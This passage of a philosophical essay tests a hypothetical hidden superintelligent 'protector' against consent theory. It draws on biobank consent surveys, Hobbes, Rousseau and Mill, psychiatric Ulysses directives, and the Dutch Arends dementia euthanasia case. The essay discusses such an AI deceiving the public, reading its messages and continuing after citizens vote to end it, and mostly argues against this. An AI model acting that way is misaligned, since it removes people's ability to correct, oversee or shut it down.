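| Stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| The evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might require making such weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
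| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Every fall from 68 percent was statistically significant, but the small rise for stem cells was not. Different people also objected to different uses. Of the 1,083 people who were willing at the start, 762 refused at least one use. The other 321, about a fifth of everyone who answered, remained willing for all seven.

These people had agreed to any research that the bank allowed, and most had understood the description, but many had evidently not pictured abortion research or biological weapons. Their concerns were mainly what De Vries and colleagues call "non-welfare interests", since using a sample in any of these ways need not hurt the donor. The paper gives the example of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe whose members gave blood for diabetes research under a consent that covered any "behavioral/medical" research. When the tribe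 later learned that researchers had also used the blood to study schizophrenia, its members were offended and angry, although they might have suffered no harm if they had never found out. The case suggests that people can object to what others do with their permission even when it does them no other harm. This weakens the defense that a hidden protector's secrets hurt nobody who doesn't learn them.

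The survey asked about hypothetical donations, and the researchers had just warned respondents that some research might worry people, which may have prompted objections. Some descriptions also mentioned unpleasant side effects, such as increased prejudice. In an earlier survey of 683 people in Michigan, Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner found that describing contested research also lowered willingness to donate, but more than 85 percent remained willing.

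A change of mind does not show that the original consent was invalid. The diner might have ordered for herself if she had known about the tripe, but she still delegated the choice. It also matters what the person asking for consent already knew, as it did with Miguel's doctor. De Vries and colleagues argue that a policy of avoiding contested topics could undermine some donors' consent. The designers of a hidden protector would know from the start that it would have to deceive people, and probably that it would read their messages, so they would have to state this on the ballot.

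The same respondents judged consent policies for society as a whole. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, report that 43.6 percent found blanket consent unacceptable and 43.0 percent found study-by-study consent unacceptable. Fewer objected to blanket consent if it came with a warning about moral concerns (28.1 percent), with information about current projects and an option to withdraw (29.2 percent), or with a list of uses that donors could rule out (34.9 percent). A hidden protector could offer the warning and the list, but not the information about current projects.

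A third of the people who would give blanket consent themselves still thought it unacceptable as a policy. The number of citizens who would personally trust a protector might therefore overstate how many want everyone to live under one.

### Blank cheques for a sovereign

Governments also do things that nobody could list beforehand. In *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data*, McKeown and colleagues warn against calling the relation between the public and health-data institutions a social contract, because it does not really resemble a contract. Some political philosophers have taken the social contract more literally, and they disagree about how much people can give up by agreement.

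Thomas Hobbes comes closest to accepting consent that leaves everything unspecified. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to authorize a sovereign. Everything the sovereign does then counts as each subject's own act, much as what an agent does in a person's name counts as hers, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of wronging him is accusing himself.

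Yet Hobbes holds that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. People give up rights to gain some good for themselves, so nobody can be taken to have given up the right to resist being killed. Even a man whom the sovereign has justly condemned to death may fight back or run.

That right is worth little to someone who cannot tell he is under attack. If a hidden protector killed a dangerous man by arranging a car accident, the man would have no chance to resist. Hobbes also says that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. Subjects of an ordinary sovereign can see when protection has failed, but people who do not know they have a protector cannot judge whether it still protects them.

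Hobbes's formula for consent also identifies the sovereign, since each person gives up the right of governing himself to "this man, or to this assembly of men". Later he argues that laws need clear signs of who made them, since otherwise anyone with enough force could publish his own commands. Although Hobbes lets subjects authorize almost anything, he assumes they all know who the sovereign is, because their consent created it.

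In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that an agreement is empty if it gives one side absolute authority and requires unlimited obedience from the other. If I owe a master everything, he can owe me nothing, so nothing he does could break the agreement. Likewise, a protector with no limits on what it may do could never exceed its mandate, and the voters who granted that mandate would not have settled anything.

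Rousseau answers the claim that a despot at least gives his subjects peace by saying that people also live peacefully in dungeons, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived in peace while they waited to be eaten. He does ask each citizen to give himself entirely to the community, but the community consists of those same citizens, who go on making its laws together. He says that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

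In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should normally let a person run his own affairs out of respect for his liberty. But someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, so he argues that respect for liberty cannot be a reason to enforce the sale. Mill has no general objection to agreements that limit freedom in particular ways, since ordinary life constantly requires them.

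People under an unlimited mandate might not live like slaves, as a defender of the protector could argue, because they would still choose their own jobs, friends and beliefs. But they would keep these freedoms only because the protector chose not to interfere, since they had reserved none of them. Mill's argument is much less of a problem for a mandate that lists what the protector may restrict and leaves the rest alone.

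### Which blanks a mandate can tolerate

Voters can most easily leave open whether and when the protector will exist. In a blinded drug trial, a patient agrees to take either the drug or a placebo without being told which during the trial. Her consent can be valid because the researchers have described both possibilities and told her about the secrecy. Somebody also keeps a record of which she received, and her doctor can find out in an emergency. A ballot could likewise describe life with and without a protector, and ask voters whether they accept not knowing which they are living in. But a trial ends. Keeping voters ignorant for life is a much larger request, and the ballot would have to state it.

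For their consent to be valid, voters can leave only part of what the protector may do unspecified. It may need freedom to choose its methods, since nobody can foresee every danger. But voters must know its purpose, the limits of its powers, and any contested act its designers already expect. For example, they could allow it to conceal how it stopped an epidemic but forbid it to kill anyone or influence an election. That would leave a great deal open, but voters would still know what they had refused.

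Consent can leave the protector's identity unspecified only in the way that a patient's consent to surgery can leave out the surgeon's name. The patient doesn't need the name because she knows which hospital will choose the surgeon and that it employs qualified people. Similarly, voters could approve a protector that nobody has built yet if they knew who would build it, what aims it would have, how it would make decisions and what tests it would have to pass. Their consent would then cover a system that met this description. If engineers later gave it different aims, or it redesigned itself, voters would not have authorized the new version unless they had also approved a rule for such changes.

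A superintelligent protector allowed only to deflect asteroids may need as much scrutiny as one allowed to manage elections. It could presumably do far more than deflect asteroids, and it would stay within its mandate only if its aims led it to. You can let a stranger hold your coat because he couldn't do you much damage if you had misjudged him. Voters would also have to judge the protector's aims before it had protected anyone, whereas the diner has probably eaten with her friend before.

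## Ulysses contracts: telling others to override a later refusal

Voters could write a precise mandate and still change their minds just when they most needed the protector. In a war scare, a government might order its engineers to find and remove whatever was jamming its missiles, and most citizens might support the order. Someone who foresaw this could propose a ballot to authorize the protector to carry on even if the public later wanted it to stop. This would be a national Ulysses contract. Whether it could work depends partly on what made the original arrangement acceptable.

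### What Odysseus arranged

In Book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, they should tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Odysseus gives the crew these instructions. When he hears the song, he signals to them to free him, but two of them add more rope. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

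Few readers think the crew wrong Odysseus. He is clear-headed when he gives the order, and he knows what will cloud his judgement and that it will soon pass. The order covers only one act, so the crew may not pick a new destination or share out his belongings. Nobody has to examine his state of mind, because anyone can see when the ship nears the island and when it has passed it. The crew know the plan, and the wax keeps them from hearing the song that has enchanted him. Odysseus can feel the ropes throughout.

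Odysseus says he is telling the crew about the Sirens because it is not right that only one or two of them should know what Circe foretold. He soon breaks this rule by hiding her warning that the monster Scylla will snatch six of his men from the ship, because he fears the crew would stop rowing and hide below. A hidden protector would treat its public much as Odysseus treats his crew at Scylla. People who propose an advance vote hope to make the protector's case more like the Sirens episode, in which the person restrained has asked to be.

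### Self-command

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about everyday versions of this problem in the early 1980s, under the name "self-command". He described people as if they had two selves that take turns being in charge. The self that wants to give up smoking can win by acting early, for instance by throwing the cigarettes away before the other self wants one at midnight.

People can ask others to help them keep a resolution. Schelling describes a clinic in Denver where a cocaine addict could write a letter confessing to drug use and leave it with the staff. They would mail it if a random test found cocaine. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to his licensing board. This would be blackmail if the addict had not agreed to it.

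Schelling noticed that the law does little to enforce promises people make to themselves, since the person who could insist on such a promise can also release themselves from it. He also doubted that outsiders can always tell which self to side with. One of his examples is a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it. When she begs, she is in pain but not deluded, and she knows more about that pain than she did when she made the request.

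The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The earlier decision has to start some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution does not qualify. By this definition, a ballot would bind nobody until engineers had built something able to resist a later order. Elster became more cautious about applying the idea to politics, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves.

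### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes a former electrician, P, who has been in hospital about twenty times. When he is manic he lets strangers into his flat, and during one episode he lost everything in it, including the bed. He feels perfectly well at these times and refuses treatment. Doctors usually wait until he has deteriorated badly before using force, and once he has recovered he thinks they waited too long. He has asked them to detain and treat him at the first signs next time, which for him include fast speech, irritability, "bible-bashing" and talk about philosophical questions.

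Gergel and Owen propose a procedure for such requests. The patient writes a directive with a clinician who knows his history, while he has the capacity to decide about treatment, and lists the behaviour that marks the start of an episode. When clinicians see this behaviour, they offer him the treatment he chose. If he refuses it, they assess whether he still has capacity, using his list as evidence. They may treat him by force only if he has lost capacity, and a tribunal or court oversees them. He can cancel the directive whenever he has capacity.

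Under this procedure, nobody may override a competent refusal. Because of the directive, doctors check the patient's capacity earlier and know what to look for. The procedure suits mania because the loss of capacity is usually real and temporary. In research that Gergel and Owen cite, 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to make treatment decisions, and patients often regained capacity in about a month.

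Under a 2008 Dutch law, by contrast, the behaviour listed in a patient's directive could itself justify compulsory treatment. One woman's directive authorized six weeks of detention and treatment if she showed two of eight signs, including unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and a "basic rejecting attitude". Gergel and Owen object that healthy people do such things too, so she might have been competent when doctors overruled her. Few patients used the scheme, partly because its safeguards were complicated. A new act on compulsory care replaced the law in 2020 and kept a form of self-binding statement.

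### What patients think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that 932 people with bipolar disorder completed in late 2017. Of these, 77 percent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The researchers then studied 565 written explanations. Of the people who wrote them, 82 percent endorsed such statements, 7 percent were ambivalent and 12 percent were opposed.

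Among the endorsers, 89 percent said illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Many described their ill self as a different person and wanted doctors to listen to their well self.

Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. But 26 of them said their thinking during an episode could still be valid. One enjoyed mania, felt productive in it and did not expect to convince any psychiatrist of this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

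The survey reached mostly people who were already in touch with a bipolar charity, and only 5.6 percent of those on its mailing list responded, a figure that includes carers. The question concerned a statement that the person wants their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode, and it did not mention force. Some respondents evidently had plans other than forced treatment in mind, since one opponent worried about people who had asked to stay at home but had become dangerous. The results are good evidence that many people with bipolar disorder distrust their own judgement when ill, but weaker evidence that four fifths would agree in advance to forced treatment.

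*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, February 2026) is the first published account of somebody using such a directive. It follows "Jessica", a mother in her fifties who feared she would lose a new job if she had another manic episode. In her document, she asked to be admitted to hospital if she became "psychotically manic". When she fell ill, she rejected the document, arguing that she had been depressed when she wrote it. This was plausible, because the drafting had paused while she was depressed. But the document contained her own note that she had recovered, along with a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity, and the clinicians relied on it. Almost a year after her detention, she still endorsed her original instructions and wanted to keep them.

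On her way to hospital she dealt with at least 13 professionals, most of whom had not heard the plan. Only two used the document, and both had been on a team that took part in the project. Hers is a single case, and she was keen to publicize such directives, so it shows that they can work but not how often they do.

### The objection from disability rights

A 2023 systematic review, summarized by Stephenson and colleagues, found 50 articles giving ethical reasons for or against self-binding directives. The most frequent dispute was about autonomy, which both sides appealed to. Critics think directives help psychiatrists overrule what a person wants now, while supporters think they help the person live by her own long-term plans. Critics also ask why the self at one time should rule the self at another, which is harder to answer when a person never recovers.

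The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a more radical position. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), it describes mental capacity as a controversial concept that depends on social and political context. It argues that taking away people's legal power to decide because they supposedly lack capacity is discrimination, and calls for an end to involuntary treatment.

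Gergel and colleagues reply that the same document supports the right of disabled people to plan in advance, and that such plans make little sense if nobody may ever conclude that a person has become unable to decide. They see a directive as a way for someone to exercise legal power over her own life, including periods when she expects to be ill. This is a good answer for people like Jessica, who asked for the treatment. It doesn't justify forcing treatment on the respondent who values his mania, and he can decline to sign a directive.

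The Committee also wants the person who writes an advance directive to decide when it takes effect and include this in the text, so that the timing doesn't depend on an assessment of her mind. Odysseus did roughly this, since his order applied near the island whatever state he was in. The Dutch list of signs also comes close. But a trigger that doesn't depend on a person's state of mind may also bind her when she is thinking clearly.

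### The law in England and Wales

Stephenson and colleagues note that English and Welsh law does not support self-binding directives, but Parliament has approved something weaker. Section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* provides for advance choice documents, in which a person with capacity records her decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission and treatment in case she later lacks capacity. Health bodies must arrange for suitable people to be told about the documents and helped to write them.

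Section 11 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* requires the clinician in charge to consider such a statement, but not to follow it. Under section 13, a valid advance refusal of a medicine carries more weight. Outside urgent cases, doctors may override it only if an independent doctor certifies the treatment and there is a "compelling reason", meaning that no suitable alternative exists or that the patient has refused every alternative too. The act therefore gives less weight to advance demands for treatment, such as Ulysses contracts, than to advance refusals.

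None of these three sections had taken effect by spring 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists a few other provisions that came into force that February and gives no timetable for the rest. In an April 2026 answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), a minister promised a public consultation on the accompanying code of practice in early 2027. Full implementation may take ten years, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

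### Insurance against one's own folly

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the poker game) made an argument that might extend the Odysseus case to a whole society. In *Paternalism* (1972), he asks when a state may restrict people's liberty for their own good. Because people know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or under great emotional pressure, he argues, it is rational for them to take out "social insurance policies" against their own later decisions by letting the state interfere in limited ways. The case is strongest for choices that are dangerous and hard to reverse. A state might, for instance, impose a waiting period on someone who wants to kill himself.

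Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus when he says he has changed his mind, because he wanted protection against that change. He compares this with an electorate that tells its representatives to raise taxes to stop inflation, knowing that it will resent the smaller pay packets. Voters could similarly tell a protector to stop them from launching missiles, expecting to be furious when it did.

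However, Dworkin recognizes that most paternalistic laws have no such specific request behind them. He bases them instead on people's consent to a system in which elected representatives may protect their interests in certain limited ways. The authorities must prove that the harm is real and likely, and they must prevent it without restricting liberty if they can, even at great expense. A hidden protector could not present its proof to the people it restrained, and they could not vote it out. They also could not check its work as people with ordinary insurance can, by finding out whether a claim was paid and comparing the payment with the policy, because they would never see a claim.

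Dworkin's argument works best for a narrow policy. Suppose voters allow a protector to delay any first use of nuclear weapons by 48 hours. First use is irreversible, and the delay ends by itself. The condition for intervening is written down, so nobody has to decide whether the country has gone mad. A delay might be harmful in a war, but voters could weigh that risk beforehand.

But a publicly known lock on the missiles might do the same job, just as the ropes hold Odysseus even though he can see them. Concealment would help only if a frightened government could remove a lock it knew about. People sometimes ask for this kind of concealment, as when a smoker asks his wife to hide his cigarettes. But he remembers asking, and he can ask her where they are when the craving has passed.

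### What would count as a society's lapse

Most disasters a protector might prevent lack such a clear trigger. If the protector is to ignore the public's orders only when the public has lost its judgement, somebody has to define what counts as losing it.

After a terrorist attack, a frightened country may support measures that it would have rejected a month earlier. Most of its citizens would still pass a test of mental capacity, even though panic seems the obvious public equivalent of incapacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people have the capacity to make a decision if they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. An unwise choice alone doesn't show that they lack it.

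Societies sometimes look back on a panic as a lapse. During the Second World War the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and in 1983 a federal commission blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". But that was four decades later, and in 1944 the Supreme Court had upheld the policy. A protector would need to recognize such a lapse while it was happening. The example is also awkward for anyone who wants a powerful guardian to rescue the public from its fears, because the authorities carried out the internment in the name of protection.

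Deception might be a better reason to override a later refusal. If a hostile state used forged evidence to convince voters that an attack was coming, they could not weigh the real facts, even if they were calm. But a hidden protector would deceive the public too, so if false beliefs about important public matters were enough to disqualify voters, the protector's own secrecy would help disqualify them.

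A society can also reach a disaster without anyone losing their judgement. Two countries may each build more weapons because the other is doing so, although both would prefer to stop. Their citizens might well want someone to restrain both sides. This is a reason for an enforceable treaty. Enforcement works better when everyone can see it, because neither country wants to disarm unless it knows the other must too.

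A society may come closest to a patient's loss of capacity when the institutions through which it decides collapse. After a coup that closes parliament and cancels elections, citizens may be lucid but have no way to issue an order together. Voters could define this trigger in advance in observable terms, for example that a national election is a year overdue. But the protector would then be acting while the public had no means of giving or refusing permission, rather than overriding its refusal, and many citizens might be longing for help.

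### Who would make the diagnosis

Odysseus's crew can judge him because they cannot hear the Sirens, and P's doctors can judge him because they are not ill themselves. In a national panic, the judges, ministers and generals hear the same news as everyone else, and some of them may have started the panic. A superintelligent protector might stay calm, which is probably the best argument for letting it diagnose the panic.

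But the protector would also have to judge opinions about itself. If its mandate listed hostility to protection as a sign of a lapse, much as the Dutch woman's directive listed a rejecting attitude, then any attempt to end the arrangement would count as evidence that it was needed. Gergel and Owen avoid this problem with patients because, in their approach, a refusal only prompts an assessment, and a tribunal can review what the doctors do. A hidden protector would assess the public without such review.

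It would also have little experience to base its decision on. P knows from about twenty admissions what his early signs are and what treatment is like, but no society has lived through the arrival of superintelligence, let alone tried a hidden protector and compared life with and without one.

The public also could not say afterwards whether the protector had been right. Some psychiatrists defend involuntary treatment with what Stephenson and colleagues call the "thank you" theory, which requires, among other things, that the patient approve of the treatment once she has recovered, as Jessica did. People who never learn that somebody overruled them cannot approve or complain, so a protector that misdiagnosed a calm majority as hysterical might repeat the mistake for decades.

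Later citizens might argue, as Jessica did, that the instruction came from people who were in no state to give it, and they could be right. Her clinicians could check a signed assessment, but for a country much would depend on when the vote took place. The *Mental Health Act 2025* requires health bodies to consider the particular benefits of writing an advance choice document within a year of leaving hospital, when patients have usually recovered but still remember the episode. People who have just escaped a catastrophe will also remember it, but they may still be terrified. Requiring two votes several years apart would make a decision based on temporary fear less likely.

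### Citizens who merely disagree

Suppose that twenty years after the vote there is no crisis. After a long public debate, 60 percent of citizens vote to forbid hidden protectors. They accept that they may be less safe, but they would rather run their own affairs. Nothing has clouded their judgement. They disagree with the earlier voters, and some of them have changed their own minds since that vote.

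Under Gergel and Owen's rule, they are free to revoke the instruction because they have capacity. A protector that stayed in place after they revoked it would be like a crew that kept Odysseus tied up long after the island was out of sight because he now wanted to sail somewhere they thought unwise.

A defender could reject the rule. Gergel and Owen quote Gallagher, who thinks the whole point of a Ulysses clause is to be irrevocable even while the person who wrote it is "technically competent". Ordinary contracts also hold competent people to promises they regret, but an ordinary contract has another party who is entitled to insist on it. A society that has promised something to itself is closer to Schelling's smoker, who can release himself. The 40 percent who wanted to keep the protector might reasonably ask for notice or some other defence against the same dangers, but it is much less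 clear that they could demand that everyone else remain under secret supervision.

Some citizens will have opposed the protector from the start. In psychiatry, the respondent who valued his mania could decline to sign a directive, and Jessica could still have hers. Nobody can opt out of a protector in this way. Those who voted no never asked to be restrained, so if the majority may restrain them, its authority must come from something other than an earlier request of theirs.

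## Advance directives: acting on an earlier wish without the person's knowledge

When Jessica's doctors detained her under her Ulysses contract, she knew what they were doing and could argue with them. An advance directive often takes effect without its author noticing, because she is unconscious or too ill to remember writing it. This makes it a closer parallel to a public that votes for a hidden protector and later doesn't know that it is acting.

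Following an advance directive raises few difficulties when the patient is unconscious. If a woman refuses a ventilator in writing and then falls into a permanent coma, she has no present wishes that conflict with what she wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the law first developed directives for conditions like hers. Dementia is harder because the patient may have new wishes that conflict with the old ones.

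### Precedent autonomy

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that autonomy matters, even when people make choices that are bad for them, because it lets each of us shape a life according to our own values. Someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, but she could when she wrote her directive, and her last years are part of the life she was shaping. Dworkin calls her right to have that decision respected "precedent autonomy". He rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best, since we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them, as when smokers who would rather quit go on smoking. That view would give directives little weight, because nobody is an expert on a condition she has never been in.

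Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he begs. If he is of sound mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. But if the accident has also deranged him, and he will be appalled to learn of the transfusion when he recovers his senses, Dworkin argues that giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, although he is asking for it. The cases differ because only the sane man is able to cancel his earlier decision. The expected regret doesn't explain the difference, since we would give blood to the sane man even if we were sure he would regret it tomorrow.

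By this test, as by Gergel and Owen's rule for psychiatric patients, people living under a hidden protector could still cancel their earlier vote. A defender could not treat their failure to do so as evidence that they still consent. If the sane man's doctors had made him forget his document and then kept it from him, we could not infer anything about what he wanted from his failure to cancel it.

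Dworkin also requires that the patient actually made an earlier decision with their present circumstances in mind. Relatives cannot meet this requirement by arguing that refusing treatment would have been in character.

### Margo

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student remembered her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known" (quoted in Wijsbek and Nys, *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, 2022). Dworkin imagines that years earlier, when she was well, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, or even asking to die. He thinks her doctors would violate her autonomy if they ignored it.

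He also thinks that following it would be good for her. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain or boredom. They also have critical interests in bringing about what they value, such as a parent's interest in her child doing well, whether or not she ever hears about it. Margo's contentment satisfies her experiential interests. But if she had believed that ending her life in dementia would degrade it, avoiding that end would be a critical interest, and Dworkin thinks she keeps it even after she no longer understands it.

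Wijsbek and Nys accept most of this but distinguish killing from letting die. They argue that treating Margo against her earlier refusal would violate her autonomy, but declining to kill her would not, because nobody has a right to be killed.

Dworkin's distinction creates a problem for Tegmark's Protector God, which satisfies an experiential interest by preserving people's feeling that they control their own destiny. Someone who wants to actually run her own life, or not to be deceived about it, has a critical interest that the protector would damage even if she were content. She may also have a critical interest in her grandchildren's survival, which a hidden protector could serve without her knowing. Only she can say which of these critical interests matters more to her, and she would have to decide before the concealment began.

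### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, Margo's doctors should ask what would be best from now on for the patient in front of them. It may be sad that her earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can go back and fulfil them. Dworkin answers that some past interests can still be satisfied. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he has died.

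Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also argues that people with dementia have a disability, and that others have moral and legal duties to safeguard their interests. She thinks these duties, together with the weaknesses of deciding in advance, support limits on the power of directives.

One such weakness is that a healthy person may not be able to imagine life with dementia and may fear it more than she needs to. Wijsbek and Nys reply that she can learn a lot by watching and talking to people who have it. She may also object to being content in that state. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that happily watching the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror for him. Severe dementia also can't be compared with using a wheelchair, which many people dread and then adapt to, because the patient no longer has the capacities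 to reconsider her values.

If Dresser is right, a vote held decades ago would do little to justify what a hidden protector does now. The protector would have to show that each act was good for the people it now protects. Somebody else has to judge what is good for Margo, but citizens can judge for themselves, so a protector that cared about their present interests would have a strong reason to ask them.

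### Whether the later patient is the same person

Some philosophers think that a person survives only if enough psychological connections hold, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Severe dementia breaks most of these. If it breaks enough of them, then on this view the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and her doctors are applying her instructions to someone else. *Advance euthanasia directives and the Dutch prosecution* (Hughes, 2020) quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that directives would then be "sinister devices to subjugate other persons".

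Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it didn't. Wijsbek and Nys argue that human beings are not persons all their lives. A baby becomes a person gradually, and someone with severe dementia may cease to be one, but they are the same human being throughout. Families assume this when they say that *she* has changed.

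Buchanan and his co-author Dan Brock accept that a new individual might emerge. They think the old directive has no authority over that individual if she is a person. If she is not, they think the earlier person has something like a property right to decide what happens to her, much as people may decide what happens to their own corpses. Hughes objects that this treats a living human being as an object. Jeff McMahan avoids the question of identity by arguing that a person's special concern for her own future should weaken as her psychological connections to it weaken, even if she remains the same individual.

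This objection hardly affects people who vote for a protector and live on under it. Twenty years later they still have most of their memories, and they would be the same people even if the protector had erased their memory of the vote. Their grandchildren are different people who never made that decision, so something else would have to bind them to it.

### Jaworska's middle position

Dworkin treats autonomy as a single capacity to act from one's own convictions. Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes his claim that patients with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to work out how to live by that value. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her daughter but be too confused to plan a visit to her. Before her illness, she may have valued independence above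 everything and asked not to be kept alive with dementia. Now she cares about her family but no longer about independence.

Dworkin would follow her directive, because she can no longer govern her own life. Jaworska would follow her present values, and thinks that whoever decides for her should help her put them into practice. If a patient has only passing wants and no values, her earlier wishes carry more weight. Jaworska has argued in later work that even then, an interest as vital as survival can outweigh a serious earlier interest in how one's life story ends.

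A superintelligent protector might see everyone as like the woman in this example, since people care about their children but cannot work out how to protect them from an engineered virus. If Jaworska is right, the protector would have to find out what people care about now, including whether they still accept being deceived. It would not be entitled to replace their values with its own, or with those they held on the day of the vote.

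### The Dutch dementia case

In April 2016 a doctor in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had asked in writing for euthanasia but did not know that it was happening. Wijsbek and Nys use the pseudonym Mrs Cornel for her.

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it, reports it and meets six requirements of due care. Two of these are that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, and that her suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Under the Euthanasia Act of 2002, a written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. The requirements then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the act does not specify the changes.

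Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's in 2012, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent. She did not want to enter an institution. In January 2015 she revised the directive to ask for euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe" and "at my request", according to RTE (2016), the annual report of the Dutch euthanasia review committees. She had also signed a printed clause accepting that a doctor might act on the directive even if she might have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

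As she declined, she often said at home that she wanted to die, and then added, "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia to her, she thought it went too far. When he mentioned the nursing home, she said she might want it then.

She moved into the home in March 2016, and her husband asked its geriatrician, Marinou Arends, to carry out the directive. Mrs Cornel no longer recognized herself in the mirror. She wandered the corridors at night, banging on doors to find her husband, and told staff up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked three times whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel never said yes. Arends consulted the family, the staff who cared for her and two independent doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. All agreed that the conditions for euthanasia were met.

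On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends put the sedative Dormicum in Mrs Cornel's coffee. Arends had discussed this with the family but not with Mrs Cornel, who she thought would refuse it if asked. After 45 minutes she injected a second dose. When she later began to inject the drug that would induce a coma, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family held her down while Arends quickly gave her the rest. Arends wrote in her report that Mrs Cornel had resisted physically. She interpreted the movement as a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

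### The conflicting rulings

The review committee found that Arends had not acted with due care. It thought the revised directive could mean either that the document should replace a spoken request or that Mrs Cornel expected to make the request herself. Because death is irreversible, Arends should have followed the second, narrower reading. The committee also held that she had "overstepped a boundary" by using a hidden sedative to prevent resistance, and that she should have stopped when Mrs Cornel sat up. A patient may still be able to refuse a needle even if she cannot understand euthanasia.

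*Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes how the medical disciplinary boards then ruled on the case. In July 2018 the regional board reprimanded Arends. She had said that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had told her she did not want euthanasia, and the board objected that people with dementia keep the right to refuse it. The board also thought Arends should at least have tried to tell Mrs Cornel what she intended to do. In March 2019 the central board agreed but reduced the reprimand to a warning, mainly because Arends had investigated so thoroughly.

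Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request or, alternatively, with murder, though they asked for no punishment. This was the first criminal prosecution under the 2002 act. The District Court of The Hague acquitted her in September 2019. It reasoned that Mrs Cornel's directive would have been pointless if she had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment, since she would merely have been giving notice of a later request. It also saw no sense in asking someone who did not understand euthanasia to confirm that she wanted it.

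Wijsbek and Nys suggest that Mrs Cornel may have written "at my request" to satisfy the Dutch medical association, which at the time still expected patients to confirm their wish just before euthanasia. Her geriatrician had told her about this requirement. Buijsen thinks her reason remains a mystery.

The Procurator General, an independent official at the Supreme Court, then brought both the criminal and the disciplinary case before the court to clarify the law. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019), such appeals have no legal consequences for the parties. On 21 April 2020 the court upheld the reasoning behind the acquittal and rejected the central disciplinary board's reasoning. It held that the boards had relied too heavily on the committee's approach and had wrongly left no room for interpreting the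 directive.

### What the Supreme Court allowed and required

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) allowed doctors to interpret a written request in the light of circumstances that reveal what the patient intended, and not only by its wording. It also allowed them to give medication beforehand if the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably. It set these conditions:

- The patient must have asked for euthanasia specifically for the situation in which advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will.
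- She must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Dementia alone can cause such suffering, but there must be signs of it.
- The doctor must watch for behaviour or remarks which show that her condition is not the one she described.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of the usual one.
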